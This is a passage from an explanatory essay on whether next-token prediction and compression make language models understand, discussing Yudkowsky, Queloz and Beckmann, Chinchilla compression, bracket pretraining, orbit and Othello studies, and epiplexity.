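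Gwern wrote that the argument had always felt too much like a magic trick. Other algorithms can in theory solve any problem, but they would need computers bigger than the universe. Subtle inferences might reduce the loss so little that learning them would take more text than exists. Models might keep absorbing literal facts without learning anything deeper, or abstraction might need a different architecture. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because, after training only to predict the next token, it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. This is evidence that training can produce the hard inferences, which the size of the last bits alone could not establish.

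### Predicting compared with writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that predicting human-written text can take more than human intelligence. His reason was that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it.

A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to factor each product, which fast programs also cannot do in the chain-rule example.

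Yudkowsky's second example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A program that only has to produce a realistic list can choose a text, compute its hash and print the hash first. The generator in a generative adversarial network is in this position. In this older kind of system, one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. A language model cannot choose the text in this way, because its loss depends on the text that actually came next.

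Ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to produce. Researchers learn what to report in the results section of a paper by running the experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky also imagines someone who needs no insight to make up nonsense words such as "mongo", and a mind that knows the speaker well enough to give this word a probability of 20 per cent. Encoding the word would take 2.3 bits using that mind's prediction, compared with 23.5 bits if every string of five letters were equally likely.

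Time also matters, because people often spend hours or days on a text, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky put at roughly 200. Later models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Rae was technical lead for this work at Google DeepMind by the time of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Scaling "Thinking"*.

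These examples show that the training task can reward abilities beyond the human level, and researchers have since built controlled cases in which a predictor must learn more than the data's generator contained. But they don't show that training reaches any particular level of ability. Yudkowsky explicitly says that a GPT model will not learn to factor large numbers, however much its loss would fall if it did. Models might also fail to learn less extreme inferences. If an ability would save bits, that is a reason to look for it in a trained model, but it doesn't prove that the model has it.

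Readers of the essay objected to its statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". They pointed out that more intelligent people are better at most of what people do, so there is no limit to how well one can do the task of being human either. Yudkowsky then endorsed a weaker reading, that human ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly. The reader who proposed this reading noted that the same is true of chess and of calculating digits of pi.

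Another reviewer noticed that the essay moves from a claim about the task to a claim about the system. It argues that GPT models are trained to predict, but its title calls them predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* finds a similar confusion in people who dismiss language models as mere predictors. The post argues that a human predicts sensations at the same level of description at which a language model predicts tokens. Neither description establishes what happens inside the human or the model. The demands of the task therefore support Yudkowsky's more cautious conclusion, that a model good at predicting text need not think the way people do.

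A reader can also understand a text and still predict it poorly. A mathematician can follow every step of a proof and have no idea whether its author will call the next variable *k* or *m*, and a good reader of a novel may be poor at guessing its next word. These failures add bits to the code length just as a failure to follow the argument or the plot does, so a high loss is weak evidence that a reader doesn't understand.

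### Kepler's laws and a stenographer's shorthand

Some theorists treat compression and understanding as the same thing. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of program length, wrote in 2006 that "comprehension is compression". In *Lossless data compression by large models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) say they have shown, under reasonable assumptions, that "all understanding or learning are compression". An earlier version of their paper was titled *Understanding Is Compression*.

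The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld stated the idea more carefully in 2018. As Queloz and Beckmann summarise it, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that they have a compact representation of it and a process for getting useful information out of that representation. Requiring the information to be useful adds a condition beyond short code length, because a very short file can be useless for answering questions.

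Queloz and Beckmann deny that compression is the same as understanding, and their main example comes from astronomy. In the sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with unprecedented precision. Johannes Kepler later condensed two decades of these records into three laws of planetary motion. A clever stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating recurring terms, without learning anything about the planets.

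An invented example shows how far code length can mislead here. Suppose each catalogue entry consists of standard wording, which takes 100 bits, and one angle, given to the nearest arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree). The angle has 21,600 possible values, so it takes 14.4 bits. Shorthand cuts the wording to 20 bits, which saves 80. Kepler's laws predict the angle to within two arcminutes either way, which leaves five possible values, or 2.3 bits, and saves 12.1.

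| Encoding | Wording (bits) | Angle (bits) | Total per entry (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 14.4 | 114.4 |
| Shorthand | 20 | 14.4 | 34.4 |
| Kepler's laws | 100 | 2.3 | 102.3 |
| Both | 20 | 2.3 | 22.3 |

The file needs to state the laws and the size and shape of each orbit only once, so they add little per entry in a long catalogue. On these figures the stenographer saves 80 bits per entry and Kepler only 12, so the stenographer produces the smaller file. The best code uses both methods, and to that extent the compression argument is right about the ideal compressor. A real compressor with limited capacity or training might find the shorthand but not the laws, and still produce a much smaller file than Kepler. Researchers have tested directly whether networks that learn to predict orbits also find the laws behind them.

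Testing on new data doesn't fully separate the two methods either. The stenographer's abbreviations would still save bits in next year's catalogue, and in any other book with the same notation, even though they can't be used to predict where Venus will be next month.

A .zip program shrinks a novel with no grasp of the plot, so it looks like an even clearer case of compressing text without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann agree that the program doesn't understand the plot, but add that it exploits real patterns by finding repeated strings and giving shorter codes to common symbols. These patterns amount to crude expectations about what comes next. One can reveal these expectations by appending each possible next character to a text in turn and seeing which one lengthens the compressed file least. Text generated this way is mostly noise because the expectations are so shallow.

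They conclude that compression is "promiscuous", meaning that very different structures can shorten the same data, so one has to ask which structure a given compressor uses. A compressor of Brahe's catalogue may use the structure of the solar system or that of the notation, and a language model may use the structure of the world that text describes or only relations among words. There are also degrees in between. A model that captures English grammar has found much deeper structure than a table of common word sequences, even though grammar is a feature of language and not of the world it describes.

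Queloz and Beckmann say that a system understands a domain if it has a mental model of how the parts of that domain depend on one another, and the model helps it predict and compress the domain's data. Compression is then a by-product of understanding, which they call its "representational shadow". This is fairly close to the identity claim, since anything that meets the definition also compresses, but their definition ties understanding to a particular domain. A low loss on text about planets could come from a model of planets or from a model of how people write about planets, so we can't tell from the loss alone whether a system understands astronomy.

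They suggest other signs of understanding. A system that understands a domain should cope with unusually hard cases and answer questions about what would happen under different conditions. Its errors should follow a pattern that reflects the limits of its assumptions, rather than being erratic like those of a system without understanding. It should also be able to explain the principles involved, although this is a better test for people than for machines.

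The reason lies in how people come to understand things. Queloz and Beckmann describe the formation of a mental model as the minimising of a sum,

L(D|M) + λL(M)

where L(M) is the length of the model, L(D|M) is the length of the data given the model, and λ sets how much a short model matters. With λ equal to 1, this is the description length defined earlier. People have strong reasons for a high λ. Their memories are limited, they need to show others quickly that they know what they are doing, and they need to teach. Three short laws serve all of these purposes. A neural network trained only for accurate prediction is under much less pressure to be brief, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to arrive at what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. If they are right, the absence of neat laws inside a language model is no proof that it fails to understand.

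The account has more trouble explaining understanding that people cannot put into words, such as a judge's practical wisdom or a chess grandmaster's feel for a position. Queloz and Beckmann reply that these people must also have compressed models, because they can handle new cases. They may be right, but if success on new cases counts as evidence of compression, the account is hard to test, because it is difficult to imagine an example of understanding without compression.

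### Logic with a single connective

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different difficulty in 1993 by describing a compression that makes its subject harder to follow. Textbook logic uses several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one connective can replace them all. This connective, now called the Sheffer stroke, is written ↑, and A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). In 1917 Jean Nicod found a single axiom, with twelve letters and eleven strokes, from which all of propositional logic follows.

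Hardly anyone reasons in this system. "A if and only if B" takes three symbols in the ordinary notation, and with the stroke it becomes

((A ↑ (B ↑ B)) ↑ (B ↑ (A ↑ A))) ↑ ((A ↑ (B ↑ B)) ↑ (B ↑ (A ↑ A)))

Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy, and the total description length supports this, because the Sheffer version shortens the model but lengthens the data given the model. Suppose both notations put the connective in front of its arguments, so that neither needs brackets. The ordinary notation has seven possible symbols (A, B and the five connectives), and a three-symbol formula takes about 8 bits. The Sheffer version has only three possible symbols, but its formula is 23 symbols long and takes about 36 bits.

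After a few uses of "if and only if", a good compressor would shorten its code by defining it once and abbreviating it from then on. The same is true of the other connectives. The shortest code for a large collection of ordinary arguments would therefore reintroduce the textbook notation, which is a point in favour of the compression view.

Proofs are a harder case. Nicod's axiom and a textbook set of axioms both generate every theorem of propositional logic, so neither requires storing the theorems themselves. But deriving a familiar theorem from Nicod's axiom can take many more steps, and description length doesn't measure the number of steps. Queloz and Beckmann rightly add a separate requirement that people be able to manipulate a model in thought. Because this requirement is needed, description length alone can't measure how well someone understands the subject.

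Whether reducing logic to one connective is useful also depends on the purpose. The discovery that one connective is enough was an advance for logicians who study logic itself, but using only one is a nuisance when checking an everyday argument.

### How models and people sort things into categories

The codes discussed so far are lossless, but concepts work more like lossy compression, which discards detail. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a photograph that takes about 25 megabytes as raw pixels and about 3 as a JPEG, yet viewers rarely notice the missing detail. The word "bird" likewise covers thousands of species and leaves out most of what distinguishes them.

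Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models and people balance brevity and detail in the same way. They digitised three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people had rated how well items fit a category, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. For example, a robin is a typical bird and a bat is not. The team then extracted embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each word, from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. This required access to the networks' internals, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5.

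They first grouped the embeddings with k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster. They then compared the clusters with the human categories on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical. The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings at the networks' input and about 0.55 at the best internal layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are even older and simpler, came close to the best scores of modern language models. Sorting words into broad categories evidently takes only simple statistics about which words occur near each other, so success at it is weak evidence of understanding.

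The models did worse on differences within a category. Shani and colleagues measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category name, and compared the results with the human ratings. BERT's correlation was 0.38, and most models trained to predict the next token were below 0.15. This tests only one distance inside the network, so a model might still answer correctly when asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird.

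For the balance itself, the team defined a score, with lower values counting as more efficient:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, so it is high when there are many small categories. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. With β set to 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning and help them reason flexibly.

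The comparison shows much less than it appears to, because k-means minimises distortion, one of the two terms in the score. Suppose four items have embeddings at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, for a distortion of 0.25. If people group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, because they care about a property the embedding doesn't capture, the distortion is 25. Complexity is 1 bit in both cases, so with β = 1 the scores are 1.25 and 26. The human grouping scores worse because distortion is measured in the model's embedding space, and it would score worse whether or not it was efficient by the properties people care about. The choice of β is also somewhat arbitrary, since it trades bits against squared distances.

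Shani and colleagues found no correlation (coefficient −0.20) between the score and results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. They conclude that efficient compression does not predict ability, but the finding applies only to how compactly a model clusters words. Bits per character is a different quantity, and a model can have a low loss on text however its clusters are arranged.

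They also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of its training. Its agreement with the human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 steps. It improved slowly over the next 400,000 steps, while the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. The broad categories appeared early, much like the easy savings in Gwern's account.

A lossy code can be judged only against a purpose, which for a base model is predicting text. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, the research paper behind Conklin's essay, found that pretraining brings models close to the information bottleneck bound, a theoretical limit on how little information a representation can retain while still predicting its target. Pretraining puts no pressure on such a model to keep human judgements of typicality except where they help predict what people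 write. The paper also found that open-weight models compress differently from one another, probably because their data and training recipes differ.

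## Whether trained networks find the structure that different data share

An ideal compressor would use every regularity that two datasets share, but a network trained by gradient descent is not guaranteed to. The most direct test is to train a network on one kind of data and measure how many bits it needs to compress another.

### A text model that compresses pictures

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) paired an arithmetic coder with Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind had trained on web pages, books and program code. They used the models to compress a gigabyte of photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each piece was either a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels or about a tenth of a second of an audiobook. The models' weights stayed fixed, and no context carried over from one piece to the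 next.

The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original. PNG and FLAC, the standard lossless formats for pictures and sound, had an advantage because they compressed the data uncut.

| Compressor | Pictures | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
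| Small Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |

The largest Chinchilla model compressed pictures and speech further than the two formats designed for them. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for it, 43.4 per cent for pictures and 16.4 per cent for speech. These sizes leave out the model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes. Leaving them out is right here because Sutskever's K(Y|X) also treats X as already available, and the weights are what the network has kept of X. It would be absurd in a practical compressor.

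It is less clear what the training on text contributed. Knowledge of English can't have helped much with the speech, because a tenth of a second is shorter than most words. Delétang and colleagues credit in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from earlier in its input without changing its weights. They found that compression improved quickly within each piece as the model read more bytes.

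The pattern may also be quite shallow. Suppose every pixel in a patch lies within eight grey levels of its left-hand neighbour. That leaves 17 possible values out of 256, so each pixel takes 4.1 bits instead of 8, and the patch shrinks to 51 per cent of its size. A model that uses only the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar values could therefore come near Chinchilla's result without representing what the picture shows.

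The small Transformer more than doubled the size of every file. It had learned to give high probabilities to Wikipedia text and almost none to anything else, so each unexpected byte took many bits to encode. Learning to predict text evidently doesn't produce a general compressor by itself. Chinchilla had far more parameters and far more varied training text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Chinchilla probably compressed pictures using a very general ability, learned from text, to adjust its predictions to whatever came before.

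### Why next-token training rewards simple rules

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* explains how next-token training could produce such a habit. Suppose a prompt lists 16 different inputs, each followed by a yes or a no, and one of four simple rules determines all the answers. One learner stores each pair it reads and gives yes and no equal probability for any new input. Another starts by treating the four rules as equally likely and drops any rule that an answer contradicts. Both learners are always right about pairs they have already read. If they have to predict each answer before reading it, the first needs 16 bits in total to encode the answers, while the second needs at most 2 because it initially gave the correct rule a probability of 1/4.

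Ordinary training on a fixed dataset counts only the errors on examples the learner has already seen, so it can't distinguish a learner with a simple rule from one with a complicated rule that fits those examples equally well. The prequential total can, because it counts the error on each example before the learner trains on it. A learner with a complicated rule needs more examples to settle on it, and its errors in the meantime lengthen the code. A learner with all the answers built in would need no bits, but training on a great many different sequences prevents this, because answers built in for one sequence are useless for the others.

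A language model reading a prompt is a learner of this kind. Its weights hold the learning procedure, its activations hold the rule it has inferred so far, and each next token is a new example. Its summed next-token loss over a sequence is therefore the sequence's prequential code length. Training that lowers this sum over many sequences favours weights that let the model infer simple rules quickly.

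To test this, researchers trained pairs of identical Transformers on small artificial problems involving linear relationships, sums of waves or the code-breaking game Mastermind. One network in each pair predicted the next item in the prompt, as usual. The other, the control, predicted an item that had already appeared. Both had to compress the prompt into a short list of numbers first, so that the control could not simply look up the answer. With short prompts, the next-item network was more accurate on new items in all three kinds of problem. With long prompts, the two did equally well, as the theory predicts, because enough data rules out the complicated wrong answers. When a prompt contained 15 noisy points, the control fitted a wiggly curve through the noise, while the next-item network fitted one close to the true curve.

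However, the right training objective does not guarantee the right result. On Mastermind with long prompts, a small network trained from scratch by gradient descent did better than the network that learned the same examples from the prompt. The team suggests that a single pass through a fixed number of layers gives a model too little computation to fit a hard rule. GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind than a method that ignores the guess and predicts each answer as often as it has occurred so far. GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any reasoning, but its result is still a clear case of broad pretraining that did not carry over to a new task.

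Learning from the prompt can also replace learning in the weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, and varied only the context window, the amount of text a model could process at once. Scores on language understanding and general-knowledge questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. The loss on other text was lowest at about 8,192 tokens. Part of the decline in scores may have occurred because most test items were much shorter than the longest windows.

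A second experiment controls for length. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varied how many were about the right subject. Models trained with relevant documents did better when a test question came with helpful documents, but worse when it came with none or with misleading ones. Training puts less pressure on a model to store an answer that it can find in its context. A falling loss may therefore mean that a model has become better at using its context, rather than that its weights hold more of the structure of the data.

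### Brackets before English

A better test of premise 3 would use training data that shares no words, facts or topics with the target. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained networks on strings of brackets and then on English web text. In the most useful of these artificial languages, each opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string, and pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. English has similar long-distance links, such as the one between a subject and a verb separated by a clause.

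A model with a billion parameters needed 1.63 billion tokens of English to reach a certain loss. When it was first trained on 30 million tokens of brackets, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer. Each bracket token thus replaced about 17 tokens of English. The model trained on brackets first was also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Several controls make it hard to attribute this to warm-up alone. In smaller models, training first on random strings raised the final loss on English, and a language in which the second half of each string copies the first did not help either. Training first on extra English lowered the loss less than the brackets did. Hu and colleagues also made imitation bracket strings that had the right frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples but did not follow the matching rule. All of these worked less well than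 the real bracket strings, and those that preserved only the frequencies of single brackets worked worst.

The networks also reused what they had learned. Hu and colleagues studied a network's attention heads, the components that let one position in a text draw on others. They identified the half that mattered most for predicting brackets and, after the network had trained on English, switched off the other half. The network still predicted English much better than when they kept a random half or the half that had mattered least for brackets.

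This is some of the best evidence that training can find structure common to very different data, but it also shows how far training is from the ideal. The particular brackets are random, and a program that states the matching rule takes only a few lines, so the bracket corpus could save an ideal compressor no more than the length of those lines. It saved the networks half a billion tokens of training. English already contains plenty of evidence for the rule, so most of the benefit must come from making the rule easier for gradient descent to find. The amount of bracket training also mattered, and beyond a certain point more of it made the networks worse at English. Sutskever's remark that the order of the data matters for networks, though not for the ideal compressor, applies here.

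### Orbits without gravity

Astronomy gives a harder test, because the laws behind the data are known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999).

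Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on a new but closely related task. They fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need little more than those examples.

They also fine-tuned it on force strengths from 10,000 systems. To find out which law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five formulas were nonsense. In one, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When a comparison model received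 the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, while the network received only coordinates. The network could hardly infer the mass from those, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. But this can't fully explain the result, because three of the five formulas left out distance, which the coordinates do give.

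Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the move lists of 20 million games of Othello, a board game, and the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. Earlier researchers had found the state of the board in the activations of similar networks. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Transformer to attach arbitrary labels to board positions, it often gave different labels to two move lists that lead to the same board. It scored 0.703 on a scale where 1 means always giving such lists the same label, and an untrained Transformer scored 0.708. A network they fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one.

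The network can predict the next move from an incomplete board. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later, but the network can then go back through all the moves played so far, so it never needs the complete board at any one time. Next-token loss rewards a model for learning distinctions that affect the next token, but a new task may depend on other distinctions.

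In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit result partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 steps and making each step a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring steps are as unrelated for the network as distant ones, so it has to learn that step 3,000 lies next to step 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of 0.86, and points from a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. The network therefore lacked the accurate distances it would need to compute gravity.

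Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on plain numbers, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted better, but those given a long stretch of the orbit still didn't learn Newton's law. Given 100 earlier positions, a network encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. Given only the last two positions, it was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The networks given more positions were in effect using Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to the orbit and continuing it.

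The Keplerian networks also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. Here, a lower loss did not lead to the deeper law. To get Newton's law, Liu and colleagues had to withhold data that would have improved the predictions. Even then it was an easy version of the law, because every sun in their simulation had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

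The networks may still have compressed their data well. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in their data was an ellipse, and Kepler's laws described it completely. Newton's law is more valuable because it also covers tides, cannonballs and comets that pass close to Jupiter. None of these were in the data, so covering them would not have improved compression.

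### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also predict well while being wastefully organised inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Because the inputs are just positions, each hidden unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds up the final image.

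One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents from a screen of 15. Over many generations, they bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network of the same design, started it with random weights, and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull. It learned to do so almost perfectly.

The two networks look very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, symmetry appears only in the final image, and changing a weight smears the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several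 disconnected pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with one another.

The trained network's description is much longer than necessary because it describes the two halves of the skull separately. Its loss doesn't measure this redundancy, since it counts only errors in the picture. The training also went over the same pixels repeatedly, so it resembled that of the control network that predicted items it had already seen. If each pixel had come only once, a network that had learned the symmetry could have predicted the right half from the left, and its total code would have been much shorter. Language models mostly train on text that is new to them, so their training favors sharing regularities in a way that the skull network's did not.

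Kumar and colleagues argue that language models are still fractured. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three attempts out of three, but gave 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. Researchers who traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59 found that it partly relied on rough rules about what numbers near 40 and 50 add up to.

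GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that this does not settle the question, because a model may have learned enough separate tricks to cover every common case. The skull network shows that this is possible. But if so, no improvement in behaviour could count against their hypothesis. Testing it would require looking inside the model, and nobody has yet examined a large model as thoroughly as the skull network, in which every unit was inspected.

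### Whether the fault lies in the objective or the search

If training ignores the length of the network's own description, one remedy is to add that length to the loss. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2026) call such a loss asymptotically optimal if the network that minimises it compresses any dataset as well as the best possible program, apart from a fixed number of extra bits, once the network is allowed to grow large enough. They prove that asymptotically optimal losses exist for Transformers, using a new demonstration that Transformers can carry out any computation.

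Shaw and colleagues also constructed a version that gradient descent can optimise. It measures how many bits the weights take under a code that adapts to them during training, so weights that cluster around a few common values take fewer bits. On an algorithmic task, this loss favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find that solution when starting from random weights.

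This finding is a difficulty for the compression argument. Sutskever's guarantee applies to the shortest description, but the networks did not find the short solution that existed for this task, even though the loss explicitly rewarded the shortest description. The pretraining loss does not include the length of the weights, so pretraining depends still more on which solution the search happens to find. The experiment covers only one small task, though, and a large network may have many more ways to reach a good solution.

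There is also evidence that networks find shared structure better when training helps them search for it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of the original authors, followed up the work on skulls in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained a second network to compress the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network both for getting its task right and for being easy to compress. On a picture of a butterfly, this produced hidden units that respected the butterfly's symmetry much better than those of an ordinary network.

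They then tried division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 96. An ordinary small Transformer memorised its training problems in under 1,000 steps but solved hardly any others for tens of thousands of steps. At about 79,000 steps, it suddenly solved nearly all of them. This delayed jump, known as grokking, resembles the switch from stored sums to real arithmetic that Gwern had suggested. With the second network, the jump typically came about twelve times sooner. When Sheppard and colleagues left out weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero, it came more than a hundred times sooner. These figures count only the main network's steps, not the extra work of training the second one.

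Gradient descent can find the simple rule, but when the loss on the training problems is already low, there is very little pressure to find it quickly. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a language model.

### More data and more kinds of data

The usual answer to these objections is that the networks were small and saw only one kind of data. A network that draws a single skull has room to store each half separately. Kumar and colleagues concede that a network trained on trillions of skulls might have to unify the halves, and they suggest testing this. The same reasoning applies to orbits. If the training data also included falling stones and tides, one law of force would replace several separate rules, so compressing the data jointly would favor that law.

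This answer is good but incomplete, because the data has to become more varied, not just more plentiful. Vafa and colleagues used 20 billion tokens, which is a lot for a problem whose solution fits on one line. Liu and colleagues studied a simpler problem with each coordinate divided into the same 7,000 steps. As they added data, the improvement in the network's map of space slowed markedly. Cutting the number of steps to 128 helped far more. Large language models also take in numbers as tokens, so more text may not fix every weakness of this kind.

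If varied data does push networks towards the real structure of the world, different large models should come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that this is happening, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) only partly supports it. Across a diverse set of open-weight models, the overall arrangement of sentences is very similar, but which sentences are close neighbours varies more. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the orbit network, which represented the rough layout of space correctly but not the details. The similarity between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them learned from much the same web pages.

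Premise 3 therefore holds in a weaker form than Sutskever's argument suggests. Training finds structure that very different data share, and the bracket experiment shows that networks use it. But training doesn't reliably find the shortest description, even when the loss rewards one, and a nearly perfect predictor may rely on a patchwork of separate tricks or on a rule that works only for the data it has seen. For language models, the premise is most plausible where a regularity recurs in many kinds of text, since a separate trick for each would take up more of the network's capacity, and least plausible where the text covers a subject so narrowly that a few tricks are enough.

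## What a learner with limited computation can extract from data

The ideal compressor in Sutskever's argument considers every program and can run each one for any length of time, so it is a poor guide to what a network can learn. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a secret seed of 256 bits into a million random-looking bits. A program that contains the generator and the seed prints the whole string, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits. No feasible amount of training would teach a network to predict such strings noticeably better than chance, and no other feasible method would do better. The network would therefore need about a million bits to encode a string that the ideal compressor encodes in a few thousand at most.

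Unlimited computation can also make rich data look simple. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems accepted by Lean, a program that checks proofs. A short program can generate them by listing every possible text and keeping the ones that pass the check, so by this measure mathematics contains almost nothing to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which became superhuman at chess using only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both fit in a short program, so classical information theory implies that AlphaZero's network learned almost nothing, even though its weights contain megabytes of information.

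### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues propose to count only the programs that a limited observer could run. For a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can both draw samples and compute the probability of any given string within the limit. They then choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected code length of the data. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the expected code length under that program is its time-bounded entropy. Together they make up the description length defined earlier, with a time limit added. In the example of two corpora, the 5 megabits of rules in each corpus correspond to epiplexity and the 20 megabits of residue to time-bounded entropy.

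The division depends on the time limit. Suppose four programs compete to describe a million bits of data:

| Program | Hours needed | Program length (bits) | Expected code length (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all strings as equally likely | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Use some common patterns | 10 | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Use many more patterns | 100 | 80,000 | 600,000 | 680,000 |
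| Simulate the process behind the data | 10<sup>12</sup> | 2,000 | 500,000 | 502,000 |

With ten hours available, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. With a hundred it is 80,000, and with unlimited time it falls to 2,000.

Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that treats all strings as equally likely describes it as well as any other program. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little epiplexity and little entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator behaves like noise for any observer limited to polynomial time. The entropy of an n-bit output falls short of n by at most two bits plus a negligible fraction of n, and its epiplexity barely exceeds a constant.

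This result depends on the requirement to compute probabilities. Drawing samples from the generator is easy, but giving its outputs short codes requires recognising which strings some seed could have produced. A program can't avoid this by storing the seed, since the source draws a new one each time. Adding a time limit to ordinary Kolmogorov complexity would not capture this difficulty, because for any single output, a program containing the seed is both short and fast.

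Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, epiplexity can grow without limit as strings get longer. The proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, so the theory doesn't establish that real data has much epiplexity. The evidence that text contains far more structure than the proof guarantees comes from measurement.

### Estimating structure from the loss curve

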